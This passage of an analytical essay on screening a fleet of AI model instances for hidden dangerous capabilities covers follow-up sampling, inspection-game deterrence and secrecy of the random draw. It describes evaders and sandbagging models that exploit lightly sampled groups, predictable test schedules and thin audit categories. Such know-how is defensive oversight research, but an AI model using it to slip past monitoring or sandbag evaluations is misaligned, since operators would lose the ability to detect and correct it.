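where *N* is the number of passed instances, *p* the share of them that are capable and *n* the number tested. With 440 tests this comes to about 36, more than half of the 64 being estimated. One find puts the screen's corrected sensitivity at 63% and six put it at 22%, although neither result would be unusual when the true figure is 36%. To bring the standard error down to 16, a quarter of the true number, the operator would need about 1,900 tests.

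Precision depends mostly on how many missed cases the sample contains. Cronin and Vickers simulated studies of 5,000 people with a test whose true AUC was 0.750. When 10% of participants had the definitive test, in a pattern typical of screening, the middle 95% of corrected estimates ran from 0.577 to 0.860. The range was about as wide, from 0.552 to 0.819, when 60% had the definitive test but almost all of them were people with high scores. It narrowed to between 0.677 and 0.820 when only 10% had the definitive test but they were spread more evenly over the scores. The operator's 531 full tests of flagged instances therefore can't make up for a small sample of passed ones.

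Cronin and Vickers also discuss a heart-scan study with 32 false negatives. If there had been 25 or 40 instead, the corrected sensitivity would have changed by only about 3 percentage points. For the fleet's sample to contain 32 capable instances, the operator would have to test about 4,700 instances, half of those that passed.

The sample is a weak way to remove dangerous instances, because it catches about 3 of the 64 and leaves about 61 in service. If the operator drew a new sample of 440 each round, each evader would have a slightly better than even chance of still being in service after 14 rounds.

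### When the sample finds nothing

If the sample contains no capable instances, the weighted estimate is zero, so an upper limit is more informative. When the share of capable instances is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* tests is roughly e^(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. So after *n* tests that find none, the 95% upper limit on the share is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the *rule of three*.

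If 500 tests find nothing, the upper limit on the share of passed instances that the screen missed is 0.6%, or about 57 of 9,469. The operator found 36 among the flagged instances, so the screen's sensitivity could be as low as 39%. So 500 clean results could come from a fleet where evasion is almost as common as in this one.

The next table shows how these quantities change with sample size. The last column uses the rule of three and applies only when the full tests find nothing in the sample.

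| Full tests | Chance of at least one find | Average number found | Standard error | Upper limit if none found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49% | 0.7 | 77 | 284 |
| 440 | 95% | 3.0 | 36 | 65 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 6.8 | 23 | 28 |
| 2,000 | Over 99.9% | 13.5 | 15 | 14 |

An operator could combine several rounds of clean results to reduce the upper limit, but only if the instances did not change between rounds. In a fleet that keeps adapting, older results become less relevant.

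### Errors in the full test

These calculations assume that the full test is always right. If it detects only half of the evaders, only 34 of the 64 missed instances can be found, and the operator needs about 830 tests, nearly twice as many, for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The weighted estimate also settles around 34, and more sampling would not correct it. The operator would have to divide by the full test's sensitivity to evaders, which is hard to know. If that sensitivity is 50%, the limit of 57 after 500 clean results becomes about 114.

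The reason the test fails also matters, because it determines whether testing the same instance again will help. Retesting helps if each evader has an even chance of being caught every time, but it finds nothing new if the test works on one method of evasion and never on another.

False alarms can distort the estimate as much, because nearly all the sampled instances are harmless. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the full test would wrongly flag about 4 of the 437 harmless instances in the sample, and weighting would turn these into roughly 94 nonexistent missed instances. An operator should therefore confirm each positive result before weighting it, for instance by having the instance complete new dangerous tasks.

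### Testing some groups more often than others

The operator can get more from the same number of tests by sampling risky groups at a higher rate. *Neyman allocation*, named after the statistician who introduced two-phase sampling, gives the most precise estimate of a total when every test costs the same. It assigns tests to each group in proportion to

*N_h*√(*p_h*(1 − *p_h*)),

where *N_h* is the number of instances in the group and *p_h* the share that are capable. The square root is the standard deviation within the group. For rare capabilities it is close to √*p_h*, so a group with 16 times the risk should be sampled at about four times the rate.

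Suppose 48 of the 64 missed instances are among the 1,469 whose weights customers trained, and the other 16 are among the remaining 8,000.

| Group | Passed | Capable | Tests at an equal rate | Tests under Neyman allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-trained weights | 1,469 | 48 | 68 | 186 |
| All others | 8,000 | 16 | 372 | 254 |

Neyman allocation raises the average number of finds from 3.0 to 6.6 and lowers the standard error from 36 to about 28. *A Maximin Optimal Approach for Sampling Designs in Two-phase Studies* (Wang, Wang and Miao, 2023) extends the rule to many other kinds of estimate and to information that doesn't fall into separate groups. The best selection probability is again proportional to a standard deviation, conditional on the first-phase results, and is capped at 1.

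The square root also appears when the aim is to catch one offender rather than to estimate a total. Press (2009), in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, studied secondary security screening. Suppose each check selects person *i* with probability *qᵢ*, and that person is the offender with probability *pᵢ*. The average number of checks needed to find the offender is Σ *pᵢ*/*qᵢ*. With *N* people, this equals *N* both when everyone is equally likely to be selected and when *qᵢ* = *pᵢ*. It is smallest when *qᵢ* is proportional to √*pᵢ*. In a passage quoted by Schneier (2009) in *Racial Profiling No Better than Random Screening*, Press explains that strong profiling keeps retesting the same innocent people. An operator can avoid this repetition within a round by keeping records, but has to retest instances that change.

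Both results assume the risks are known. Wang and colleagues estimate the unknown quantities from a *pilot sample*, a simple random sample taken at the start of the second phase. This works less well when the capability is very rare. A pilot of 100 instances from the larger group would find no capable ones about 82% of the time. The group's estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and Neyman allocation, applied literally, would give the group no further tests.

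An evader has good reason to move into a group like that. Suppose the users of 40 of the 48 capable instances with customer-trained weights learn that the operator watches such instances closely, and they recreate the capability with tools and memory instead. Those 40 instances then fall in the larger group. At the same sampling rates, the average number of capable instances found drops from 6.6 to 2.8. The weighted estimate is still correct on average, but its standard error rises to about 42, which is worse than if the operator had sampled all instances at the same rate. An operator who had put all 440 tests into the group with customer-trained weights would find two or three capable instances there and correctly estimate that it contained 8, but would learn nothing about the 56 in the larger group.

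Every group therefore needs a minimum sampling rate. The chance of finding an evader in a group depends on the sampling rate and the number of evaders, and hardly at all on the group's size. If all 60 evaders gathered in one group, the operator would have a 95% chance of finding at least one by sampling at 5%, but only a 45% chance at 1%. A minimum rate also limits the weights, because one evader found in a group sampled at 0.1% would count as 1,000 missed instances. Groups based on things that users can't easily change should also be harder to exploit than groups based on a setting they can quickly switch.

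### Instances that share an adapter or a user

Testing instances with the same adapter as a batch would save the operator some training. But such instances tend to be alike, so a batch provides less information than the same number of unrelated instances. Survey statisticians express the loss as a *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number tested in each cluster and *ρ* the correlation between members of the same cluster. As in Begin and colleagues' formula for the effective number of agents, dividing the number of tests by this figure gives the equivalent number of independent ones.

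Suppose that the passed instances use about 947 adapters, with ten instances each, and that the 60 evaders are all the instances of six adapters. If the operator draws 44 adapters at random and tests all ten instances of each, the chance of including one of the six is only 25%. Instances that share an adapter either all evade or all don't, so the design effect is about 10, and the 440 tests give about as much information as 44 independent ones. If the operator instead draws 440 adapters and tests one instance of each, the chance of including one of the six rises to 98%. Drawing 440 instances at random, regardless of adapter, gives a 94% chance of finding an evader, which is nearly as good and simpler to organise.

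The weights must account for any grouping of instances in the sampling. If 60 instances use the same adapter and the operator picks one of them at random, that instance had at most a 1 in 60 chance of selection. If full tests then find a capability that the screen missed, the estimate should count that result as at least 60 instances. Otherwise, a lone instance and a member of a large group would get the same weight, although the lone one was much more likely to be chosen.

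Clustering also means that finding one capable instance helps locate others. If a share *p* of instances are capable and the correlation within a cluster is *ρ*, another instance in the same cluster as a capable one has a *p* + *ρ*(1 − *p*) chance of being capable too. The chance is about 0.7% for a randomly chosen passed instance. For one in the same cluster as a known capable instance, it is nearly 11% if the correlation is 0.1 and about 70% if the correlation is 0.7. Even a weak correlation can therefore justify testing the whole cluster once one capable instance is found.

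Instances can also be connected by something other than an adapter. For example, a *tenant* (a customer organisation with its own part of the service) may have shaped several instances in the same way. A shared base model is much less informative, because the whole fleet may have it.

### A cervical-screening study that lost its random sample

A study in Zimbabwe of a cheap test for cervical cancer shows how easily a random follow-up can go wrong. In the test, a health worker applies dilute acetic acid to the cervix and looks for changes. In the study's first phase, only 10% of the women who tested negative had the definitive check by *colposcopy*, an examination of the cervix under magnification. Without correction, the test appeared to have a sensitivity of 66% and a specificity of 34%. After weighting, these became 20% and 80%. Such a test can't distinguish women with the disease from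 women without it, because it flags 20% of each group.

The investigators then discovered that the study needed more colposcopies than the country could provide, and that the selection of test-negative women was no longer random. If staff had favoured women who seemed likely to be ill, for example, each extra case would have counted about ten times in the weighted result. In the second phase, nearly all the women had the definitive check, and the test's sensitivity was 77% and its specificity 64%. The weighted figures from the first phase had been badly wrong, even though the investigators had used the standard formula.

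Testers in an AI company could make the same mistake with good intentions. If they replaced some of the 440 randomly drawn instances with suspicious-looking ones and found 6 capable instances instead of 3, the estimated number of missed instances would double to about 129. Targeted tests can be useful, but the operator should run them in addition to the random sample and record them separately.

In the study's simulations, with 9% of participants ill, more than half of the test-negative women needed checking. When fewer were checked, the confidence interval for sensitivity contained the true value at most 90% of the time. This threshold depends on the size of the study and how common the disease is, so it doesn't apply generally. But the fleet would need to fully test a similar fraction of the instances that passed for its sample to contain 32 missed cases, the number that made the heart-scan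 result fairly stable.

Gaffikin, McGrath and colleagues (2007), in *Visual inspection with acetic acid as a cervical cancer test*, addressed a different weakness, which is that the definitive check might itself be wrong. They applied *latent class analysis*, which infers each patient's true condition from several imperfect tests, to data from clinics in Zimbabwe. An operator could combine several capability tests in a similar way. But the simplest versions of the method assume that the tests' errors are unrelated, and an instance that hides its ability on all of them would violate that assumption.

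### Random tax audits as a measuring instrument

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long used both random and targeted audits. Its operational audits mainly target returns that look likely to be wrong. Its National Research Program audits a random sample of returns almost line by line, sampling different groups of taxpayers at different rates. The IRS uses these random audits to estimate how much tax people underreport and to train some of the models that select returns for operational audits.

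Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether one set of tax audits could both recover underreported money and estimate average underreporting. They treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as a complete population and had each method choose 600 returns a year. Choosing the returns with the highest predicted underreporting recovered $43.6 million, but estimates of average underreporting based on those audits were off by 16.4%. Choosing entirely at random recovered $12.7 million. Their method groups returns by predicted risk and draws more often from the riskier groups, while giving every return some chance of selection. It recovered $41.5 million, and its weighted estimate was off by 0.4% on average.

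Individual estimates from the combined method varied widely around that average, with a standard deviation of 31%, compared with 14.7% for fully random selection. Henderson and colleagues could reduce the variation by setting a minimum sampling rate for each risk group, but this usually reduced the money recovered. The operator of a fleet faces a similar choice between finding more of the capable instances now and getting a less variable estimate of how many remain.

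The IRS also has an easier measurement problem because the errors it looks for are common. In the simulation, about 47% of randomly chosen returns led to an adjustment of at least $200, so 600 audits would find about 280 such returns, compared with 3 finds from 440 tests in the fleet. Federal guidance from 2018 asked for estimates of improper payment rates to be accurate to within 3 percentage points. The fleet's sample easily meets that standard, with a margin of about 0.75 points, but the standard is too loose for a rare capability, since 3 percentage points of the passed instances would be 284 instances.

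Random audits can also show what kind of case a targeted system overlooks. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, although its selection process didn't use race. The 780,627 operational audits couldn't explain this alone, because they showed underreporting only for people the IRS had chosen to audit. Elzayn and colleagues therefore added 71,878 random audits from 2010 to 2014 and used them to simulate other ways of choosing whom to audit.

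They concentrated on people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers on low and middle incomes. If the IRS had selected claimants by the total tax they actually underreported, it would have audited 0.74% of Black claimants and 1.63% of others. The actual rates were about 3.0% and 1.0%. Much of the difference arose because the IRS's main selection programme targeted wrongly claimed credits, often involving a child who didn't qualify. But the largest underreporting came from people who hid so much business income that they appeared poor enough to claim the credit.

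Those people had put themselves in a low-income group by misreporting, and audits that concentrated on credits gave them too little priority. Among the returns with the most total underreporting, 86% had underreported business income, and the average amount owed was $22,578. Among the returns with the largest wrongly claimed credits, only 27% had underreported business income, and the average owed was $9,595. The overlooked returns were also more expensive to examine, since a return with substantial business income cost about $370 and others cost $23. A sample of passed instances could similarly show an operator that the screen's questions cover one route to a dangerous capability and neglect another, though only 3 finds would be weak evidence of such a pattern.

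Even these thorough audits miss some underreporting. Elzayn and colleagues note that the known problems are mostly among people with the highest incomes, so they expect little effect on people who claim the credit. The IRS also adjusts its official estimates for misreporting that auditors struggle to find. A fleet operator would need to run separate experiments on the full test to make a similar adjustment.

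### What to do after a find

If a full test suggests that an instance that passed the screen is capable, the operator should first confirm the result, restrict the instance and keep a copy. Testers can then look for the reason it passed, such as an instruction in its memory, a particular adapter or a gap in the screen's questions. Knowing the reason helps them tell evasion from an accidental miss, which they may not be able to do from the number of such instances alone.

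The next step is to trace related instances, first those that share the adapter, then those that share a tenant, training data or copied memories. If all 60 evaders share one adapter, tracing the other 59 takes only 59 more full tests, while sampling at the same rate would take many rounds to reach most of them.

The analyst has to leave the traced instances out of the weighted estimate, because the operator chose them for their connection to a capable instance it had already found. Scaling up all 60 as if they had been randomly sampled would give an estimate of about 1,290 capable instances missed by the screen. The analyst can still use the original random sample to estimate how many there were before tracing, and the operator can subtract those it has since removed.

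Once testers know how the instance got through, they can change the screen and rerun it on the whole fleet. The new version should include tasks that the instance failed on the screen but completed in the full test. It will probably catch similar instances better than unfamiliar ones, so the operator needs to run the full test on a new random sample of the instances that pass.

That sample should be larger than the last one. Even if tracing removed all 60 evaders, another 440 tests that found no capable instances would leave an upper limit of about 65, while 1,000 such tests would lower it to about 28. A higher testing rate may also discourage users from trying again, though how much depends on what they stand to gain and lose. If tracing finds no related instances, there is more reason to raise the rate, because any remaining evaders are probably scattered and the operator will have to find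 them one at a time.

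## How much follow-up deters evasion: results from inspection games

A user who shapes an instance to pass the screen risks detection if the operator fully tests some of the instances that pass. Whether this risk deters the user depends on what the user could gain or lose and on the *follow-up rate*, the probability that a passed instance gets a full test. Game theorists study such problems as *inspection games*, in which an inspector with limited resources faces a party who may break the rules. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) traces the subject from Cold War arms control to tax inspection, pollution and quality control. The survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) notes that the inspected party may also manipulate the data the inspector relies on, as a user does when choosing an instance's screen score.

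### The rate at which evasion stops paying

Suppose a user gains *b* if the evasion goes undetected and loses *L* if the operator discovers it. The operator fully tests a passed instance with probability *r*, and the full test detects a shaped instance with probability *t*. The user's expected payoff from evading is then

(1 − *rt*)*b* − *rtL*.

If not evading is worth zero, evasion doesn't pay when

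*r* ≥ *b*/(*t*(*b* + *L*)).

With *b* = 1, *L* = 9 and *t* = 0.8, the follow-up rate is 12.5%. If that deters all 60 evaders, 9,415 instances pass the screen, as in the original fleet, and the operator runs about 1,200 follow-up tests. Together with the screens and the tests of flagged instances, the whole procedure takes as much work as about 1,860 full tests, 81% less than fully testing every instance. If the user would lose 99 instead of 9, the rate falls to 1.25%, or about 120 follow-up tests.

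Only the ratio of loss to gain matters, so the table sets the gain at 1.

| User's loss if caught | Full test detects 80% | Full test detects 50% | Full test detects 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | No rate deters | No rate deters |
| 1 | 62.5% | 100% | No rate deters |
| 9 | 12.5% | 20% | 50% |
| 99 | 1.25% | 2% | 5% |

If the full test's sensitivity *t* is below *b*/(*b* + *L*), evasion is worthwhile even when the operator fully tests every instance, because the test misses too many evaders. If the loss *L* is 9 times *b*, the test has to detect at least 10% of them. Above that minimum, doubling the test's sensitivity halves the follow-up rate needed to deter evasion, so better elicitation can save the operator a lot of testing.

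Tracing related instances can further reduce the number of full tests needed. Suppose a user runs ten instances on one adapter, and a full test that exposes one leads the operator to the other nine. The user then loses all ten if the operator draws any of them and the test works on that adapter. A follow-up rate of about 1.3%, or roughly 125 tests across the fleet, is enough to deter this user. A careful user could prevent this tracing by giving each instance its own adapter and account, but that takes more work.

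The threshold matters even if users don't calculate it. Kolokoltsov and colleagues model a large population in which people copy strategies that seem to work for others. When inspection is below the threshold, rule-breakers do better on average than everyone else, so their number grows, but it shrinks when inspection is above the threshold. Users who swap advice about which instances stayed in service could behave similarly.

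### Why some evasion persists without commitment

So far the operator has just picked a rate. But follow-up tests cost money, and an operator will be tempted to cut them when they find nothing. To account for this, let *c* be the cost of a full test and *H* the harm to the operator from an evader that stays in service. Each cell below gives the user's payoff, then the operator's.

| | Operator runs a full test | Operator doesn't |
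|---|---|---|
| User evades | (1 − *t*)*b* − *tL*; −*c* − (1 − *t*)*H* | *b*; −*H* |
| User doesn't evade | 0; −*c* | 0; 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the operator always tests, the user won't evade, and the operator then has no reason to test. But if the operator never tests, the user evades. The only equilibrium is a *mixed* one, in which each side randomises so that the other is indifferent between its two options. The operator must test at the rate already derived, since that is where the user is indifferent. The operator is indifferent when the harm that a test prevents on average equals its cost. If *x* is the share of passed instances that are evading, this requires *xtH* = *c*, or

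*x* = *c*/(*tH*).

Kolokoltsov and colleagues give the same inspection rate for a version in which the inspector also collects the fine.

Suppose each undetected evader causes harm equal to the cost of 1,000 full tests. Then *x* is 0.125%, and about 12 of the 60 potential evaders go ahead. The operator runs about 1,180 follow-up tests, which prevent exactly as much harm as they cost. Testing and the remaining harm together cost about as much as 11,800 full tests.

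In this equilibrium, raising the user's loss *L* from 9 to 99 cuts the operator's follow-up rate to 1.25% but leaves the number of evaders at 12, because *L* doesn't appear in the formula for *x*. According to Kolokoltsov and colleagues, the political scientist George Tsebelis similarly argued that changing the size of a penalty alters how often the authorities enforce the law but not the frequency of crime.

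Deterrence is weaker when an undetected evader does less harm. Even if all 60 evade, a randomly chosen follow-up test has only about a 0.5% chance of exposing one, so an operator who decides case by case will run no follow-up tests unless the harm is at least about 200 times the cost of a test. If the harm is below that level, everyone who wants to evade will do so.

### What commitment changes

An operator can do better by choosing a follow-up rate in advance and binding itself to it, which game theorists call *commitment* or *inspector leadership*. If the operator in the example commits to a rate slightly above 12.5%, say 13%, each user does better by not evading. The operator then runs about 1,220 follow-up tests and has no evaders, at roughly a tenth of the cost of the mixed equilibrium. Commitment is worthwhile here if the harm from an undetected evader exceeds the cost of about 20 full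 tests. If the harm is between the cost of 20 and 200 tests, follow-up is worthwhile only for an operator that can commit to it.

An operator has to stay committed to follow-up tests even when they succeed. If the tests deter everyone, the operator will find no evaders round after round, and somebody will propose spending the money elsewhere. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016), the inspector commits by using a roulette wheel or similar device whose probability others can verify. An AI operator might publish its follow-up rate, pay for a year's tests in advance, and have an outside body check that the tests take place.

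Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, find a similar benefit in a model of data deletion. When people ask an AI company to delete their data, the company is also supposed to remove the data's influence from trained models, which makes the models less accurate. An auditor decides how intensively to check. Lin and colleagues prove that the auditor gets more for its money by disclosing its inspection policy, because disclosure commits it to that policy. In their experiments, disclosure also left the company better off. These results compare a disclosed policy with an undisclosed one, and they don't require the auditor to say which cases it will inspect.

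### Few inspections over many rounds

Operators rescreen their instances at intervals, so a user can wait for a good moment to evade. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) analysed this kind of problem for the RAND Corporation. An inspector can examine only a few events in a longer series, such as seismic signals that might be secret nuclear tests. In the basic game, the other side can count the inspections as they happen and will break the rules at most once.

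The smallest case has two rounds and one inspection. Suppose the inspection always detects a violation, and the violator again gains 1 or loses 9. Let *p* be the probability that the inspector inspects in the first round.

| | Inspection in round 1 | No inspection in round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Violate in round 1 | −9 | 1 |
| Wait | 1, by violating safely in round 2 | 0, because an inspection in round 2 is certain |

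Violating at once is worth 1 − 10*p* on average. Waiting is worth *p*, because the violator can't be caught in the second round if the inspector has already used the inspection. The inspector does best to make these equal by setting *p* = 1/11, which leaves the violator with an expected gain of 1/11.

With more rounds, the violator does much better. In von Stengel's solution, an inspector with one inspection in twelve rounds should use it with probability 1/21 in each of the first eleven and 10/21 in the last. The violator's expected gain is then 11/21, or about 0.52, even though the loss from being caught is nine times the gain from a successful violation. Von Stengel also proves that if the inspector commits to a strategy in advance, the other side complies while any inspections remain and starts violating once they run out.

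An operator who gave each instance one full test a year would create this problem, because a user who noticed the test could evade safely until the next year. With a large fleet, the operator can avoid this by drawing a new random sample every round, since it only has to limit the total number of tests, not the number per instance. If the full test is perfect, giving each instance a 10% chance of being tested each round would remove the gain from evading. Over twelve rounds, each instance would average 1.2 tests, only slightly more than under the yearly schedule. Instances that have just had a full test must stay in the next draw.

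Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, solve a variation in which the inspector does best to inspect at a constant rate until the inspections run out. Each day a firm can dump a truckload of toxic waste or pay to dispose of it legally, and the game continues even if the inspector catches it dumping. If legal disposal costs half as much as the penalty, the inspector should inspect with probability one half each day, even if only one inspection is available for twenty days. The inspector will probably use that inspection almost immediately, leaving the firm free to dump waste for the rest of the period.

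The number of follow-up tests needed to deter evasion in a rescreened fleet depends on how quickly the user can collect the gain. If the gain of 1 builds up evenly over twelve rounds, the user risks losing 9 each round for only a twelfth of the gain. A follow-up rate of about 1.15% per round is then enough, or about 1,300 tests a year, assuming again that the full test detects 80% of evaders. But if the user can collect the whole gain between two screens, for example through one successful attack, the rate must be the full 12.5% in every round. The operator would then have to run about 14,100 follow-up tests a year, more than one for every instance.

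Von Stengel also extends Dresher's game to several violations with different rewards. The motivating example is a series of thefts of nuclear material, in which the last theft is worth most because it completes the amount needed for a bomb. The inspector's best schedule does not depend on how many thefts have already succeeded or what they were worth, which is useful because an inspector seldom knows about earlier successful thefts. An AI operator is equally unlikely to know how far a user has got with a dangerous project.

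Von Stengel proves that the result holds only if the penalty rises in proportion to the reward. Banning an account is a fixed penalty. If the last step of a project is worth 10 to the user and the loss stays at 9, the follow-up rate needed to deter that step rises from 12.5% to about 66%. A user close to finishing something dangerous is therefore much harder to deter than one who has just begun.

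### When more auditing does harm

The rate derived above also appears in a recent model of how people game automated decisions. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, add audits to the kind of game that Hardt and colleagues studied, in which people alter what a classifier measures. A firm chooses both its scoring rule and the probability of detecting each kind of fake. Gaming stops when

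detection probability × stakes ≥ rent.

The *stakes* are the difference between what a person has if accepted and what they have if caught. The *rent* is what they save by faking instead of qualifying honestly. For a user with no honest way to get the capability, the rent is *b* and the stakes are *b* + *L*. If the detection probability is *rt*, the threshold is the same as before.

In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's running example, a loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6, inflate their reported income for 0.3, or inflate their reported assets for 0.2. Acceptance is worth 1 and getting caught is worth −1, so an applicant who is caught instead of accepted loses 2. A 5% chance of detection therefore adds 0.1 to the expected cost of either deception, and the applicant inflates their assets for a total of 0.3. At 20%, inflating assets costs as much as earning the credential. At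 40%, either deception costs at least 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential.

The example also suggests that an operator could reduce follow-up by offering vetted access to users with legitimate reasons to want a restricted capability. Suppose evasion is worth 1 to such a user and vetted access is worth 0.6. The rent falls to 0.4, and the follow-up rate needed to deter that user falls from 12.5% to 5%. Vetted access doesn't change the choice for users whom no operator would approve.

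Audits can also wrongly accuse honest people. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that, when gaming is equally burdensome for all would-be gamers and does enough damage, accuracy is highest at the audit rate that just stops gaming. Auditing more can't deter anyone else, but it produces more false accusations. At high enough rates, honest applicants stop applying. If the fleet's full test wrongly flags 1% of harmless instances, a 12.5% follow-up rate leads to about 12 false accusations, and testing every passed instance leads to 94. An operator might still accept some additional false accusations, because more testing also finds capable instances that the screen missed by accident, a benefit that Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model doesn't include.

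A larger penalty can deter evasion as well as more detection does, but the two affect innocent users and the operator differently. In the fleet, a loss of 9 with 12.5% follow-up deters evasion as well as a loss of 99 with 1.25%. About 12 innocent users lose 9 each under the first policy, while about one loses 99 under the second. The total is similar, but Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that the harm of a false accusation grows faster than the penalty, so concentrating the loss on one person is worse. They find that a firm that doesn't bear this harm will choose the harshest penalty allowed and as little detection as possible, while a planner who counts the harm will choose a milder penalty and audit more. Follow-up of 1.25% would also give the operator only about 118 random tests, too few to measure how much evasion remains if the deterrent fails.

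Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a uniform audit deters users with the most to lose but not the rest. They argue that some remaining gaming doesn't mean the audit has failed, since stopping all of it may not be worth the effort. Suppose 40 of the fleet's 60 evaders would lose 9 and the other 20, who use throwaway accounts, would lose only 0.5. A 12.5% rate would deter the 40, but deterring the other 20 as well would take a rate of about 83%, or some 7,800 tests.

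### Evasion that moves to what the auditor watches least

Deterring one kind of harm can shift the problem to another. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, model a regulator that audits an AI developer for several categories of harm. Privacy rules limit how precisely the regulator can measure them, and it can follow up on only some. The developer knows how the regulator has divided its attention and puts more effort into reducing the harms the audit is likely to detect.

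In the worked example, three categories each start with a harm of 1, but the regulator considers harm in the first category three times as important as harm in either of the others. When the regulator watches all three equally, the developer reduces each harm to 0.838. When it moves most of its attention to the first category, the developer reduces that harm to 0.687 but lets the other two rise to 0.952 each. Total harm weighted by importance falls from 4.19 to 3.97, but the unweighted total rises from 2.51 to 2.59. Concentrating the audit therefore helps only if the regulator is right about which harms matter most.

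Burnat and Davidson also propose a method for dividing attention that accounts for the developer's response and aims to reduce an index of harm that gives more weight to poorly observed categories. In simulations with unequal weights, the index was 13% to 20% lower than when the regulator divided its attention by importance alone, except when privacy limits were tightest. But they have not tested whether real developers respond to audits in the way the method assumes. A fleet operator faces a similar risk if its full test covers computer intrusion thoroughly and biology lightly, because users who know this have more reason to shape instances for biology.

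In *Stackelberg security games*, a related family of models, a defender has to spread limited protection over many targets. The defender commits to a randomised plan, and the attacker observes it before choosing a target. According to Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, the US Federal Air Marshals Service, the Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport have used such games to plan patrols. Kim and colleagues propose using them to decide which training data to audit, how to divide human and AI reviewers between subjects such as medicine and coding, and which models to deploy for which tasks. They focus on the people and institutions around a model and deliberately avoid treating the model as an agent with its own aims. They set out a research programme but don't test it. They identify estimating payoffs as a main difficulty,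 and the payoff estimates are also the weakest part of the 12.5% calculation.

### Evidence from tax audits

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, tested deterrence in an experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and none of the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

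Evasion was close to zero on income that employers, banks and others had reported to the authority, and substantial on income that only the taxpayer reported. Both the earlier audits and the letters led people to report more of the income that nobody else reported, but had no effect on income that others had already reported. This fits the theory well, because people cheated where detection was unlikely and cheated less when they expected an audit. It also suggests that an operator should use records that a user can't edit, such as logs of training jobs and tool permissions, because they can make evasion harder to hide without more full tests.

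A later experiment fits the theory less well. In *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, Bérgolo, Ceni and colleagues (2023) sent letters to more than 20,000 firms in Uruguay with truthful but varying information about the probability of an audit and the size of the penalties. Firms told about audits paid more tax, but their responses didn't match a calculation of expected gains and losses. Bérgolo and colleagues concluded that audits work partly by frightening people. If AI users respond the same way, announcing a follow-up programme could deter many of them, but their behaviour probably wouldn't change sharply at 12.5%.

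Most people under inspection may not need deterring. *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter on the theory of verification, observes that inspected parties choose to act legally in the vast majority of cases. The follow-up rate matters for the minority who are tempted to evade, and among adapted AI models and their users, that minority could differ greatly from ordinary taxpayers or firms. Taxpayers also have a lasting legal identity, which many users of AI services lack.

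### Where the theory fits AI badly

The theory applies best to an identifiable user who wants something of moderate value and has much more to lose. It is much less useful when a model sandbags of its own accord, because nobody knows what value of *L*, if any, to assign to deleting or retraining it. Follow-up can still reduce sandbagging by finding such models so that the operator can retrain or remove them. But it finds only the models that the full test exposes, so over time the remaining sandbaggers would increasingly be ones that can evade that test too.

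Even with human users, the operator has to guess *b* and *L*. A guess that is wrong by a factor of ten can change the required follow-up rate from 1.25% to 12.5%, and the people with the strongest reasons to evade are unlikely to describe them honestly. An operator can make *L* less uncertain by taking a deposit that the user forfeits if caught. If the full test detects 80% of evaders, follow-up can deter evasion only if the total loss is at least a quarter of the gain.

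A banned user who can open a new account loses only the time and money needed to start again. If they can return the same day under another name, their loss *L* may be close to zero, and the table shows that no realistic amount of testing would then deter them. An operator may therefore have to make accounts harder to replace before follow-up can deter anyone. Identity checks and shared lists of banned users could help, but they also burden honest customers and may exclude people who have good reasons for anonymity.

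The most serious difficulty is that one success could be catastrophic. A user who values a mass-casualty attack at 1,000 and would lose 9 if caught is deterred only if the chance of detection is above 99%. If the full test detects 80% of evaders, even following up every case can't achieve this. The simple game's formula for *r* also leaves out the harm to everyone else. An operator who sets the rate by that formula will deter users with modest aims but may not deter the most dangerous ones.

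Follow-up is still useful against users it can't deter, because it reduces their expected gain and lets the operator learn that they exist. At a follow-up rate of 12.5%, each evader has a 10% chance of detection per round. If all 60 kept evading, the operator would find about six of them in the first round, with a 99.8% chance of finding at least one. It could then trace related instances and change the screen. Detection is slower against a lone evader with a single instance, which has a 90% chance of going undetected for one round and a 28% chance for twelve. If one round is long enough to do catastrophic harm, the operator also needs to limit what an instance can do after it passes the screen.

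## Keeping the screening criteria and the random draw secret

A follow-up rate of 12.5% deters users only if they can't tell which instances the operator will fully test. If the operator announced the results of the random draw in advance, about 52 of the 60 evaders would learn that they could evade without risk. An operator might also want to hide parts of the screen, such as its questions or its threshold. Some of this information can stay secret much longer than the rest, and hiding some of it can make screening less accurate.

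### What an operator can hide

Users learn something from every round of screening because they can see which of their instances stay in service. The table shows what each secret protects against and how much of that protection remains after users have seen repeated results.

| What the operator hides | Evasion it hinders | What repeated results reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Preparing an instance for particular questions | A growing share of the questions, since the instance sees them |
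| Scored features | Changing only the features that count | The features, slowly, as users compare instances that passed with others that didn't |
| Threshold | Scoring just below the cut-off | The cut-off, quickly |
| Timing | Appearing harmless only during the screen | The schedule, if it is regular |
| Follow-up rate | Evading because the rate is known to be low | A rough estimate, from how many evaders the operator catches |
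| Random draw | Appearing harmless only when drawn | Nothing about the next draw, if each one is new |

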